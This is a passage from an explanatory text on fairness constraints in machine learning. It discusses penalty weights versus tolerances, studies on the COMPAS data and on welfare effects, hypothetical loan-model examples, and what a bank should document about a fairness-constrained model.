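A weight or multiplier is easier to judge when the loss has familiar units. If the loss is the error rate, a multiplier of 0.2 means that narrowing the gap by one more percentage point causes about 20 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. In the earlier lending example, a weight of \$25 meant the bank would give up as much as 25 cents of profit per applicant for each percentage point. A manager can argue about numbers like these. The complaint that a coefficient has no meaning on its own is much stronger for a logistic loss or a penalty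 on mutual information.

### Is a tolerance easier to choose?

A tolerance is easier to interpret than most weights, but the bank still has to choose its value. Barthakur and Chamon tested how much this choice matters on the COMPAS data. They trained models to give every group the same rate of positive predictions as the whole population, either exactly or within a tolerance, using a smooth surrogate for these rates. They repeated the comparison on ten random splits of the data.

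Barthakur and Chamon measured disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the disparity was comparable to that under exact equality, and the multipliers were indistinguishable. With a tolerance of 0.01, the disparity and the multipliers both changed noticeably. Barthakur and Chamon conclude that choosing a tolerance is difficult and that requiring exact equality avoids the difficulty.

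The first conclusion is reasonable, because one percentage point sounds negligible and wasn't. The limit also applied to each group's distance from the overall rate, so two groups on opposite sides of that rate could differ by two points. But a looser limit is supposed to permit a larger disparity, so the change doesn't show that 0.01 was a bad choice. Exact equality is also a choice of tolerance, zero, and often the one that worsens the objective most. With 1,000 people per group, sampling error alone can move a measured gap by about four points, so the bank couldn't confirm on new applicants that it had met either limit.

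A tolerance is therefore easier to state and check than a weight, but not clearly easier to get right. The bank can pick a provisional tolerance, train the model, and use the multiplier to estimate how much the objective would worsen if the tolerance were tightened by one more point. If the bank would not knowingly accept that trade-off, it can revise the tolerance and say why.

### When a smaller gap helps nobody

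Both forms assume that a smaller gap is better. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, challenged this assumption by counting how many people in each group receive the good outcome. They studied linear support vector machines, a type of classifier, with a limit on the covariance surrogate of Zafar and colleagues. They proved that any nonzero tolerance that affects the optimal classifier can be tightened by some amount without making either group better off. In some cases, tightening leaves both groups worse off. They also demonstrated these effects on census income data.

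Three hypothetical loan models show how this can happen.

| Model | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 45% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With a tolerance of 0.20, the bank uses model 1. If a regulator tightens the tolerance to 0.10, the bank switches to model 2, which has the lower error of the two permitted models, and both groups get fewer loans. Model 3 would have helped group B, but the objective measures only errors and the constraint measures only the gap between the groups. Using a weight doesn't avoid this problem, because any weight above 0.2 on the gap also selects model 2.

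The theorem shows that some tightenings are harmful, but not that most are. Because the limit is on a surrogate, tightening it may not reduce the gap in acceptance rates. Fewer acceptances aren't always a loss, as the credit simulations by Liu and colleagues showed. The theorem is still a good reason to look at both groups' acceptance rates as well as the difference between them.

The bank could also set a minimum acceptance rate, such as 40% for group B. Of the models with a gap of 0.10, only model 3 would then qualify. Barthakur and Chamon tried a stricter version on the COMPAS data, prescribing the rate of positive predictions for every group. A rate of 0.5 gave the same test accuracy as ordinary demographic parity and a similar disparity between groups. Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

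Hu and Chen also work backward from a model's decisions to welfare weights, the importance that a social planner would have to attach to each person for those decisions to be optimal. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they gain from a little more of the good. The method is less informative for yes-or-no loans, because with these weights every loan adds the same amount to total welfare, and any other way of handing out the same number of loans would be equally good.

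### What to document

A bank that uses a penalty can provide most of the information missing from the formula by reporting a few numbers with the model. For the second region and a weight of 0.075, it would report the following entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weight | 0.075 |
| Fairness term | absolute gap between the groups' average predictions |
| Loss function | squared error, averaged over applicants |
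| Gap reached | 0.05, compared with 0.20 without a penalty |
| Loss given up | 0.0056 in squared error |
| Stated tolerance | 0.05, set before training |

Readers can't interpret the weight without the next two rows. The bank should measure the gap on the test sample and report each group's rate beside it, so that readers can see whether one group gained or both lost. To report how much the penalty raised the loss, the bank needs to train the model once more with the weight at zero. If the model makes decisions, the number of extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants would be clearer than a difference in loss.

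If training found the true minimum, the weight also gives a regulator a lower bound on how much the loss would rise for each unit by which the limit is tightened. For a neural network, this bound is only a rough guide. A constrained model needs almost the same table, with the Lagrange multiplier in place of the weight.

If the bank never set a tolerance, the last row should read "none". Any later change to the weight should be listed with the gap before and after it. For example, the entry for a change in weight from 0.075 to 0.05 would also show that the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.10.
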